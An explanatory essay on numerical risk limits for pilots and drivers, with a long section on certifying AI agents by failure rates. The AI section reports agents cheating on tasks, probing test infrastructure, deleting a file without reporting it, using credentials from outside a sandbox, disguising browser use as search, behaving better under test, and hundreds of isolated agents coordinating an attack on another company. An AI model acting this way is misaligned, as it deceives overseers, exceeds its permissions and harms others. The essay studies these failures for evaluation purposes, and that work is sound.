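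A case described by Gray and colleagues shows how a doctor can estimate one person's risk. An air force transport pilot aged 49 had narrowed coronary arteries but no sign that his heart was short of blood. Studies of people with similar amounts of calcium in their arteries suggested a risk of about 1 per cent a year, and records of US Air Force aviators with similar narrowing suggested 1.1 per cent. Gray and colleagues thought that giving up smoking, taking a statin and exercising might cut his risk by up to half. They estimated his chance of a heart attack or sudden death at 0.5 to 1 per cent a year and concluded that he might safely return to flying transport aircraft if he kept to the treatment. If he started smoking again, his risk would rise above 2 per cent.

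His calculated risk was just above the accepted limit at first, and fell below it once the estimated effect of treatment was included. That estimate is based on real studies, but nobody could tell from them whether this man's risk was 0.8 or 1.2 per cent.

### Lorry drivers, car drivers and the Risk of Harm formula

For drivers, the Canadian Cardiovascular Society developed a formula in the 1990s that compares people who drive different vehicles for different amounts of time. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Driven to despair*, a British report, reprints the derivation:

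RH = TD × V × SCI × Ac

RH is the risk of harm, the yearly probability that the driver will kill or injure someone else because of a sudden heart problem. TD is the share of time the person spends driving. V adjusts for how dangerous the vehicle is. SCI is the yearly probability of sudden cardiac incapacitation, and Ac is the probability that such an event at the wheel will kill or injure another person.

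The society based the last figure, Ac, on Canadian reports of drivers who died or lost consciousness at the wheel. Fewer than 2 per cent of these events hurt anyone else, so it set Ac at 0.02 for every driver. It set V at 1 for heavy vehicles. Commercial drivers were in about 2 per cent of all Canadian road accidents but 7.2 per cent of fatal ones, and dividing 2 by 7.2 gives a V of 0.28 for cars.

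The society still needed an acceptable level of harm for the formula, and Canada had no published standard, so it looked at a driver whom the existing guidelines already allowed on the road. A lorry driver could return to work three months after a heart attack if they had no symptoms in ordinary activity, passed an exercise test and had no disqualifying heart rhythm disturbance. From the available data, the society could not estimate such a driver's risk of cardiac death at less than 1 per cent a year. Some of those deaths would not be sudden, but strokes and faints would offset at least part of the difference, so the society used 1 per cent as the driver's yearly risk of sudden incapacity.

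The society assumed that an average commercial driver spends a quarter of their life at the wheel, or six hours a day:

0.25 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00005

The society assumed that Canadians accept a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 that a driver will kill or injure someone else.

It then applied the same level of harm to a private driver, who spends about 4 per cent of their time driving, or roughly an hour a day. The unknown is now the driver's yearly risk of incapacity:

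0.00005 = 0.04 × 0.28 × SCI × 0.02

SCI = 0.223

A private driver with a 22 per cent chance of sudden collapse in the next year is therefore no more dangerous to others than a lorry driver with a 1 per cent chance. Time at the wheel accounts for a factor of about six in that difference, and the vehicle for about three and a half. The same calculation for a taxi driver, who drives a car for as many hours as a lorry driver, gives a limit of about 3.6 per cent.

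The Canadian formula limits harm per year, so a person who drives half as much is allowed twice the risk of collapsing. The aviation rule makes no such adjustment for how much a pilot flies.

The two calculations also count different victims. The Canadian formula covers harm to other people but not to the driver, who, unlike a pilot's passengers, is presumably free to take the risk.

### The British limits and epilepsy

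The DVLA sets its limit for the risk of a sudden disabling event at 20 per cent a year for drivers of cars and motorcycles and 2 per cent a year for drivers of large lorries and buses. It took these figures from older studies and says later risk-of-harm calculations "revalidated" them.

Under the Canadian formula, a car driver at the British limit of 20 per cent has a yearly risk of about 1 in 22,000 of harming someone else, close to the Canadian standard. A lorry driver at the British limit of 2 per cent has a risk of 1 in 10,000, twice that standard. On these inputs, Britain is more lenient than Canada with lorry drivers but almost equally strict with car drivers. British traffic may differ from Canadian traffic, and other inputs might bring the British results closer to the Canadian standard.

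For epilepsy, the law sets a period without seizures, which a doctor can check, instead of a percentage risk. The usual period is one year for a car and ten for a lorry. According to DVLA, someone who has had only one unprovoked seizure can drive a car after six months, or after a year if an underlying cause may make another seizure more likely. They can drive a lorry after five years if they have taken no epilepsy medication in that time.

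DVLA also takes account of changes in treatment. A Medical Research Council trial randomly assigned patients with controlled epilepsy to continue or stop their medication. Stopping raised the risk of a seizure in the first year by 40 per cent. DVLA's advisers therefore tell drivers not to drive while they come off the medication and for six months afterwards, even if they feel well. A seizure-free record achieved on medication is weaker evidence of a driver's fitness once the medication stops.

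DVLA's advisers use the same 2 per cent limit for heart disease. In March 2024 the Secretary of State for Transport's Honorary Medical Advisory Panel (2024) discussed lorry drivers with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. If such a driver could not take an exercise test, the panel wanted a clinician to confirm that the driver had no symptoms and that the risk of a sudden disabling event was no more than 2 per cent a year.

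The European Union's *Directive 2006/126/EC* (2006) used the same figure. It barred people with brain damage that made seizures more likely from driving a lorry or bus until the yearly risk had fallen to 2 per cent. *Directive (EU) 2025/2205* (2025) replaced it in October 2025.

### What the limits rest on

The Canadian standard is circular. The society accepted 1 in 20,000 because existing guidelines let certain lorry drivers work after a heart attack, so applying the formula to those drivers is bound to show that they are safe enough. If the old guidelines were too lax or too strict, the formula repeats the mistake for every other heart condition and for private drivers. Nobody had published the figure before, so Canadians could hardly have agreed to it.

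The Canadian Cardiovascular Society's *Assessment of the Cardiac Patient for Fitness to Drive and Fly* (2003) called the standard "arbitrary" and based only on what had been acceptable historically. In its 2023 update, the society kept the 1 and 22 per cent limits and again described the standard as arbitrary. It argued that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary because no licensing jurisdiction had put one into law, but that claim overlooks the European directive.

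Countries chose the aviation target of one fatal accident in 10 million hours when their airlines were already approaching that rate. The target's origin is therefore similar to that of the driving rule, although the aviation rule looks better founded because it derives the accepted risk for a pilot from a target.

Mitchell and Evans, who proposed a revision of the 1 per cent rule in 2004, found that aviation authorities accepted a much higher risk from machinery. They estimated that the acceptable rate of engine failure in a twin-engine aircraft was about 5.8 per cent a year, according to *USAFSAM Aeromedical Consultation Service Medical Risk Assessment and Airworthiness Matrix* (Mayes, Keirns and colleagues, 2023). An aircraft with one engine left and an aircraft with one pilot left are not equally safe, but the comparison suggests that the 1 per cent rule is somewhat strict.

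The doctor's estimate of an individual's risk also has problems, because medical researchers rarely count sudden incapacity itself. The Canadian panel had to use sudden deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, shocks from implanted defibrillators and fainting instead. Some of these might not disable a driver. For example, a defibrillator can go off in someone who stays conscious. A count of heart rhythms also leaves out strokes, which can disable a driver.

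Aviation doctors have often used death rates from heart disease to estimate the risk of sudden incapacity. These rates include people who die after hours of warning and leave out people who collapse but survive. The two errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so for every disease.

A limit also does little good if the examination misses the disease. *Off the Mark* (Werfelman, 2012), by an aviation journalist, reported that a common method of identifying pilots at risk of heart trouble had missed about half of those who soon developed it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A23-01* (2023) counted eight accidents since 2000 in which investigators listed a commercial pilot's cardiovascular disease as a cause or a risk. The board asked the transport ministry to keep its examiners' screening methods up to date, and the recommendation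 was still open in March 2026.

Many incapacitations are not caused by the diseases for which doctors calculate a yearly risk. In two surveys of airline pilots, in 1968 and 1988, about 30 per cent said they had been incapacitated during a flight, most often by a stomach upset. Only about 4 per cent thought it had directly threatened the flight. ICAO recommends separate meals for the two pilots, which protects a flight against food poisoning better than any medical standard could.

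No trial has tested whether the limits prevent crashes. The Canadian panel found that nobody had randomly assigned some heart patients to drive and others to stop. It also acknowledged that its evidence does not show how often people with each condition crash or how much it helps to stop them driving. The evidence supports the estimates of how often patients collapse, at least roughly, but there is no comparable support for the claim that 22 per cent is the right limit.

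A stricter limit would not necessarily be safer. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* points out that an airline that grounds older pilots with minor health problems may replace them with healthier but less experienced ones. There is little data on how well experience protects against accidents, so nobody can say at what limit the loss of experience would outweigh the lower risk of incapacitation.

### Why doctors keep the numbers

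The main defence of stating a number is that it makes decisions more consistent. The Canadian Cardiovascular Society argues that one threshold lets it apply the same standard to people with different heart conditions and different classes of licence. Otherwise, a heart rhythm specialist might bar patients from driving at a level of risk that a heart valve specialist would accept.

Evans (2009), in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots*, made a similar case when he was ICAO's chief of aviation medicine. He argued that a numerical target reduces the influence of "eminent opinion", meaning a senior doctor's view that prevails because of who the doctor is. He also argued that it lets a heart specialist who knows nothing about flying give useful advice, because the specialist can estimate the patient's yearly risk and the aviation doctor can compare it with the limit. Evans added that pilots'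 unions had accepted the approach.

Consistency is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that the limit is arbitrary. Speed limits are also arbitrary, in that nothing special happens at 70 miles an hour, but drivers are better off with a posted limit than with each police officer's own opinion. However, consistency doesn't show that the number is right, because a limit applied equally to everyone can still be too strict and ground pilots unnecessarily.

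A second advantage, which the defenders emphasize less, is that errors in a written calculation are easy to find. Because the workshop stated its assumptions explicitly, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas could replace the 10 per cent with 3 per cent decades later and recalculate the result. They could not have done that with the verdicts of a board of eminent specialists.

The Canadian panel noted that other experts had used different methods for conditions outside the heart, and it had not checked whether their recommendations matched its own. A driver with epilepsy and a driver with heart failure might therefore still face different standards, even though each set of guidelines is internally consistent.

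Some organisations have moved towards a risk matrix, which combines the likelihood of a medical event with its severity. A matrix can account for a migraine or a mild heart rhythm disturbance, which may impair a pilot without disabling them, whereas the 1% rule treats every event as complete incapacitation. Mayes and colleagues built a matrix for the US Air Force by adapting its existing grid for aircraft faults. When they applied it to 99 old cases, 88 decisions stayed the same, eight became less restrictive and three became more restrictive. The close agreement may mean that the old rule worked reasonably well, but it may also reflect the habits of the doctors, since the same medical service made both sets of decisions.

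A risk matrix still needs an estimate of likelihood, and for many illnesses nobody has one. Evans called this the chief disadvantage of the numerical approach, particularly in psychiatry, where doctors must still use their judgement. There was also no such estimate for the accountant EVR, who could no longer manage his life after brain surgery, although his IQ was intact. He had no attacks to count, so there was no yearly rate to compare with the 1 per cent limit.

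## Whether a risk threshold can be set for AI agents

Aviation doctors can apply the 1 per cent rule because they can estimate how often similar pilots collapse, and because a workshop once chose how many crashes to accept. A regulator who wanted to certify AI agents by the same kind of number would need five premises to hold:

1. Serious failures occur at a stable rate.
2. Testers can estimate that rate.
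3. Someone knows the exposure, which for an agent is the number of runs.
4. One certificate holder's failures are independent of another's.
5. Society has agreed how much harm it will tolerate.

For pilots, the first four hold well enough to use, and the fifth comes from custom. All five are weaker for AI agents, some more than others.

### An invented certificate

Suppose a company's agent handles invoices and payments and carries out 10 million runs a year. (Every number in this example is invented.) Once in 10,000 runs it makes a serious misstep, such as changing a supplier's bank details without permission. In 99 of every 100 such cases nothing can come of it, perhaps because the agent was working on a draft. Where harm is possible, the company's checks catch nine missteps in ten and miss the other one. The expected number of harmful events a year is:

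10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1

The last two fractions reduce the risk from a misstep by a factor of a thousand, the same reduction the second pilot provides in the aviation calculation. If the regulator accepts one harmful event a year, it can certify the agent at a misstep rate of 1 in 10,000.

The agent then becomes popular, and customers run it a billion times a year. The model, the checks and the certificate are unchanged, but the same calculation gives 100 harmful events a year, or about two a week. The misstep rate would have to fall to 1 in a million to bring that back to one a year.

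Because the 1 per cent rule limits risk per hour flown, more flights also mean more crashes. But an airline that wants a hundred times as many flights needs roughly a hundred times as many pilots, and a doctor examines each of them. A company can multiply an agent's runs by renting more computers, with no new examination. A certificate for an agent would therefore need to state a maximum number of runs, or a maximum misstep rate that falls as the number of runs increases.

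### Whether the rate stays the same

Medicine doesn't need a perfectly constant rate, because most changes in a patient's risk are slow or have a cause a doctor can ask about, such as coming off medication.

A few sentences of instructions can change an agent's failure rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Stricter instructions cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A customer who rewrites an agent's instructions may therefore change its failure rate without knowing whether it has risen or fallen.

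Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it relies on change. They also analysed self-driving cars, an AI system with a longer public record, using tests by four companies on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies reported 479 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. Disengagements per mile fell at two companies and showed no clear trend at the other two. At Waymo and Pony AI, the variance in the monthly counts was two to three times what would be expected if disengagements occurred independently at a constant rate.

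A regulator could reasonably assume a stable failure rate for one model with fixed instructions, fixed tools and one kind of work. That certification would be much narrower than a pilot's, because a pilot can move to another airline without any change in cardiac risk.

### How many clean runs it takes

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would still have a 5 per cent chance of happening:

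(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983.

In the invented example, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A tester can realistically run software that many times, but a doctor could not test a patient that often. After the hundredfold growth, the tester needs 3 million clean runs to show a rate below 1 in a million. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. If each run cost a dollar, the developer would spend several million dollars on evidence about one version of one agent.

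The runs also have to differ from one another, because 3 million correct runs on the same invoice show only that the agent can handle that invoice. If the method of checking catches only half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many clean runs.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts, the size of the well-known test set AdvBench, to find out whether a model produces harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate. If the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean result is about fourteen times as likely from the safer model. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it is only 1.3 times as likely. If they are 1 in 100,000 and half that, a clean result is almost equally likely from either model.

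Kaur then assumed that 100,000 independent trials is the practical limit. With that many trials, even a perfect score cannot double the odds in favour of the safer model if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concluded that existing tests are adequate for common harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can get round this limit. If a team of attackers would break nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is safe. But Kaur's two success rates are illustrations, and measuring real ones would require a supply of models already known to be safe or unsafe.

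The statistics can also be more elaborate than the assumptions justify. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops certificates for agents that work in several steps, but warns that they hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. When those assumptions change, the number of attempts a certificate covers can change substantially.

### The rates that testers publish

Several organisations already publish misbehaviour rates, and these look very high beside 1 in 10,000. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest figure was 62.8 per cent, for Google's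 Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, and tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

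Even GPT-6.2 Astra cheated about once in 125 runs, eighty times as often as the hypothetical agent makes a serious misstep. But Gray Swan and Anthropic measured elicited rates, meaning they chose or built situations likely to bring out the behaviour. A cardiologist's treadmill test works in much the same way, and the share of patients who develop chest pain during the test is not their yearly risk of a heart attack. The test result is useful because researchers have followed patients afterwards and counted how many with each result fell ill.

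OpenAI has done a follow-up of this kind. Its usual safety tests include prompts from real conversations, chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. Researchers compared the test results with what happened after release in 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The tests had correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of the 13 cases, about as many as would be expected by chance.

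Tests designed to elicit misbehaviour probably overstate how often it occurs in ordinary work, where the situations that prompt it are rarer. They can also understate it, because some models recognise a test and behave better in it, and because real work includes situations that no tester thought of. There is no standard correction for either error.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on how it is detected. NIST, the US standards institute, cautions that its counts show what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from one set of cybersecurity tasks, whereas Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts.

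Monitoring agents' real work should give a closer estimate of how often they take unwanted actions. In an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a group of unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, or fewer than 1 in 10,000. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one run. If a run has 200 completions and each carries an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of an unwanted action, about 2 per cent of runs will contain at least one. Anyone setting a threshold for agents would have to specify whether it applies per completion or per run.

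### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Since nobody can run an agent a billion times before release, researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller samples. Because a model's output varies randomly, a query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) called this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measured it for up to a thousand queries and examined how the highest probabilities rose with the number of queries.

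The growth followed a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, then for large n:

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The team fitted the constants C and k to the ten worst queries in the test. As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing the harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. When n grows tenfold, the left side of the equation falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three-quarters of its value. Two more tenfold steps bring it to 3.9, so one query in 100,000 should have about a 1-in-50 chance. In this example, a test of 1,000 queries predicts a query far more likely to produce the harmful output than any in the test.

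The team tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low. They also forecast how likely different background instructions were to lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had produced such an answer, which is when a forecast is most useful.

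Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of this kind but poor for a licensing decision, because the British limits for lorry drivers and car drivers differ by that same factor. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, assumed that queries in use would resemble those in the test, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

*Predicting the tail* addresses only half of the problem if the test queries are unlike real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) addresses the other half by testing on real conversations. The researchers took recent conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, had the new model write one instead, and counted the bad replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its typical forecast of how often the new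 model would misbehave in use was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix. For coding agents, they had another AI model imitate the tools, and a model that tried to distinguish these simulated runs from real ones did no better than chance.

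OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method could therefore test the invented agent's original limit of 1 in 10,000, but even if each run were a single message, it could not test the limit of 1 in a million that the agent needs after it grows.

Another approach, importance sampling, estimates how often a model fails by testing a version altered to misbehave more often, then correcting for the difference. If the original would produce a certain harmful output once in a million tries and the altered model produces it once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A thousand tries of the altered model are enough for a rough estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this method to show that some models that look safe would still produce harmful outputs at the scale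 of real use.

The correction fails if the altered model misbehaves differently from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that when the altered model seldom produces one of the original's kinds of failure, the few examples get enormous weights and the estimate can collapse. A researcher can't easily detect this, because nobody has seen the missing failures.

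Methods that search for failures have a related weakness. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that automated attacks show where and how a model fails, but not how likely those situations are to arise. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier methods beat the simple baseline of running the original model until it had produced enough examples of the behaviour and then training on those.

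*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to make a model's risk easier to forecast by training the model so that the line Jones and colleagues drew through the worst cases fits better. If the method works on large agents, a developer could choose a slightly less capable model whose risk a regulator can estimate. Medicine has no equivalent, since a doctor can lower a patient's risk but can't make the patient's heart easier to predict.

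### Predecessors instead of similar patients

Gray and colleagues estimated their transport pilot's heart risk from a reference class, a group of comparable cases with a known failure rate. His reference class was people with similarly narrowed arteries. There were many of them, they had already lived through the years in question, and narrowed arteries affect most people in much the same way.

A new AI model has only a few predecessors to compare it with. To test how useful they are, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that it would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation came closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but a statistical test showed no overall advantage.

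That suggests a regulator could start from the old model's record. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models, and the simulation did better than the old model's record for eight of those 11. The record was a good guide mainly for rates that changed little, and nobody knows before release which those will be. It is no guide to a behaviour the old model never showed, such as calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1.

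### Counting the runs

Pan and colleagues complain that operators of AI systems rarely record how much the systems are used, so failure counts cannot be converted into rates. The four Californian companies had to report mileage, and ranking them by failure counts alone would have produced a different order.

For AI agents, the most accessible records are complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, 121 of which an AI model rated as severe. Nobody knows how many runs produced those reports. The rate of severe cases would be about 1 in 83,000 if there were 10 million runs, and about 1 in 83 million if there were 10 billion. Many users also never report failures, and some may blame the agent for their own mistakes.

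This premise is the easiest of the five to make true, at least in part. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can count the runs, and a regulator could require it to publish the number, as California did with miles. Runs are much harder to count for models that anyone can download and run privately. The count should also separate out runs in which harm is possible, since a million summaries of meeting notes add little to the risk from an agent that can make payments.

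A doctor can also be only so wrong about exposure, since even a lorry driver who never stopped would drive only four times the six hours a day assumed in the Canadian formula. But the number of times an agent is run can grow a hundredfold in a year, so an exposure figure that was accurate at certification may soon be useless.

### One flaw in every copy

One pilot's seizure doesn't make another pilot more likely to have one, so an aviation authority can add up small risks across thousands of pilots and expect a fairly steady total. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, so whatever makes one copy pay a false invoice will probably make the others pay it too.

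Harmful events can cluster without changing the average, which makes the average a poor guide. Consider two hypothetical agents that each cause one harmful event a year on average. The first causes about one every year. The second has a hidden flaw with a 1 per cent chance of being triggered in any year, perhaps when a supplier adopts a new invoice format, and it then causes 100 harmful events within days. The second agent would most likely have a spotless record for decades. Both agents meet the same threshold, but a regulator would presumably want to treat them differently.

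Shared flaws also affect the worked example's multiplication, which assumed that the company's checks miss one misstep in ten. If the checker is another copy of the agent's model, it may miss the same missteps that the agent makes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. In the worst case, the checker catches nothing, and the example's one harmful event a year becomes ten.

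Agents can also influence one another directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages while taking a cybersecurity test, and 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the most likely number of attackers would have been zero. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

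Having identical copies also makes flaws easier to find and repair. Testing one copy in effect tests them all, and a developer can fix a flaw in every copy at once, whereas doctors have to treat epilepsy one patient at a time. But these advantages don't justify treating a million copies as a million separate certificate holders.

### People who want the agent to fail

Aviation doctors can treat the timing of a pilot's heart attack as random because nobody gains from causing one. An attacker can choose when to target an AI agent, and can choose one with access to payments over one that summarises meetings. Harm may therefore be possible in nearly all missteps caused by attacks, instead of 1 in 100.

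Gray Swan pays the public to attack models, and its contests give some idea of how much effort is available for attacks. In one contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 per cent succeeded. In an earlier contest on agents, run with Britain's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

Attacks on the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (the rule of three in reverse). The attacker can then reuse the successful method against every copy of the model until the developer blocks it. During that period, the failure rate depends mostly on how many people know the method and what they want, and examining the agent cannot reveal either.

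A threshold for random failures can still be useful, just as a pilot's medical certificate is useful even though it doesn't measure the risk of hijacking. But the regulator would need a separate limit for attacks, perhaps a minimum effort needed for an attack to succeed, because a yearly rate has no stable meaning for attacks.

### How much harm is tolerable

AI agents are too new to have a custom like those from which doctors derived the limits for pilots and drivers.

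Developers mostly describe the remaining risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, claim by claim, that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". Even if an expert finds these judgements well supported, a regulator can't tell from them how many harmful events a year would be too many.

The aviation calculation also has a simple outcome to count, a fatal accident, whereas an agent's mistake might cost a customer ten pounds or expose a hospital's records. Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, but they note that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The average therefore depends heavily on the catastrophic failures, which testers are least able to estimate.

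A limit for one well-defined job is more promising. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices could find out how often its human clerks pay the wrong account and require the agent to do at least as well. This limit would be as circular as the Canadian standard, because it assumes the clerks were good enough. But the company knows how many invoices it handles and what a wrong payment costs, and it can keep the model and its instructions fixed while it runs 30,000 test invoices. The clerks' record would give no starting point for a limit on the risk that hundreds of agents jointly attack another company, and the test invoices would provide almost no information about that risk.

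## Judging by performance tests or by diagnosis

A licensing authority can judge drivers by their performance or by their diagnosis. A functional test measures how well someone performs the task or something close to it, such as driving on a public road with an assessor in the car. A diagnosis-based rule allows, restricts or bars a person based on a named condition. Britain's dementia rules, for example, are diagnosis-based for lorry drivers and largely functional for car drivers.

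Diagnosis-based rules are cheap to apply because the patient's own doctors have usually made the diagnosis already. They also treat people with the same condition alike, regardless of the weather or the examiner's mood. But they bar some people who drive well. A functional test gives those people a chance to show that they can drive, but it requires a trained assessor for every applicant, and the assessor sees less than an hour of driving.

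Diagnosis can also be inconsistent. *Driving and dementia*, a guide for British clinicians, treats people with moderate to severe dementia as unfit to drive, but acknowledges that early or mild dementia has no clear definition. One doctor could therefore judge a patient's dementia to be mild while another judges it to be moderate.

### A road test on a day without a seizure

Suppose a driver has a seizure once a month, at random times. A road test lasts about 45 minutes, and a year contains about 11,700 periods of that length. The chance that one of the year's twelve seizures falls within the test is about 1 in 1,000, so this driver would almost certainly pass, even though no authority would license them. The British limit for car drivers is a 20 per cent risk of a seizure in a year. A driver at that limit would have a seizure in about one test in 58,000.

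This is why doctors judge episodic risk from diagnosis and history instead.

A persistent impairment such as dementia is present during the test, but the assessor will see it only if the route requires the ability the person has lost. Someone who can no longer judge a gap in fast traffic may drive without mistakes around a quiet housing estate.

### Predicting the road test from the clinic

Doctors want to predict who will fail a road test without sending every patient for one. *Prediction of Fitness to Drive in Patients with Alzheimer's Dementia* (Piersma, Fuermaier and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of doing this. The study recruited 81 Dutch patients with Alzheimer's disease and 45 healthy drivers aged 70 to 87, all of whom wanted to keep driving.

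Each participant first spent about four hours with the researchers, who interviewed the participant and, separately, someone who knew them well, usually their partner. The researchers also tested the participant's memory, reaction time, attention and knowledge of traffic rules. In a hazard perception test, the participant looked at 25 photographs taken from the driver's seat and decided for each one whether to brake, lift off the accelerator or keep going. Finally, the participant drove a simulator with pedals, a steering wheel and three large screens.

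On another day, an expert from the Dutch driving test organisation sat beside the participant in the participant's own car and rated 60 aspects of their driving. The expert did not know the diagnosis or any of the earlier results. The researchers counted a "doubtful" verdict as a fail.

Thirty-five of the 81 patients passed the road test, as did 40 of the 45 healthy drivers. If the test is right, barring everyone with the diagnosis would have stopped 35 competent drivers, and clearing everyone else would have let through five people who did not pass. The patients were volunteers with mostly very mild dementia, so the share of able drivers would be lower among patients in general.

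The researchers then built a score from each kind of assessment and used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well it separated the patients who failed from those who passed. If you pick one patient who failed and one who passed at random, the AUC is the probability that the score rates the one who failed as the worse driver. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1.

Among the 55 patients with complete results, the cognitive tests had the highest AUC of the three methods, at 0.946, followed by the simulator at 0.856 and the interviews at 0.796. Combining all three gave an AUC of 0.974.

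To use such a score, a doctor has to choose a cut-off. With one cut-off, the combined score classified 51 of the 55 patients correctly (92.7 per cent), clearing one unsafe driver and failing three safe ones. A stricter cut-off caught all 27 unsafe drivers but failed five of the 28 safe ones. Whether catching one more unsafe driver justifies failing two more safe ones depends on how one weighs a lost licence against a crash.

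The interviews did worst. No patient thought they should stop driving, yet more than half failed. However, asking whether they drove as safely as in middle age did help to predict the result. So did the distance they had driven in the past year, perhaps because people who find driving hard drive less. Interviews could be even less reliable for patients with frontal lobe damage, who may be better at explaining good driving than at doing it.

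In the simulator, patients who later failed on the road tended to approach a junction too fast and to join a motorway too slowly, forcing the car behind to brake. But 23 of the 81 patients and more than half of the healthy drivers felt dizzy or sick in it, and the researchers had to leave out their simulator results. About seven in ten of the patients who felt sick went on to fail the road test, compared with about half of those who remained. The 92.7 per cent therefore comes from a group that had lost many of its worst drivers because the simulator made them sick.

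### Trying the method on new patients

A more serious weakness of the figure is that Piersma and colleagues calculated it on the same patients they had used to choose the measures. They started with more than fifty measures and kept the ones that best predicted the road test. With so many measures and so few patients, some will match the result by chance, and those matches won't carry over to another group. The researchers said nobody should use the method until someone had repeated the study on other patients with Alzheimer's disease.

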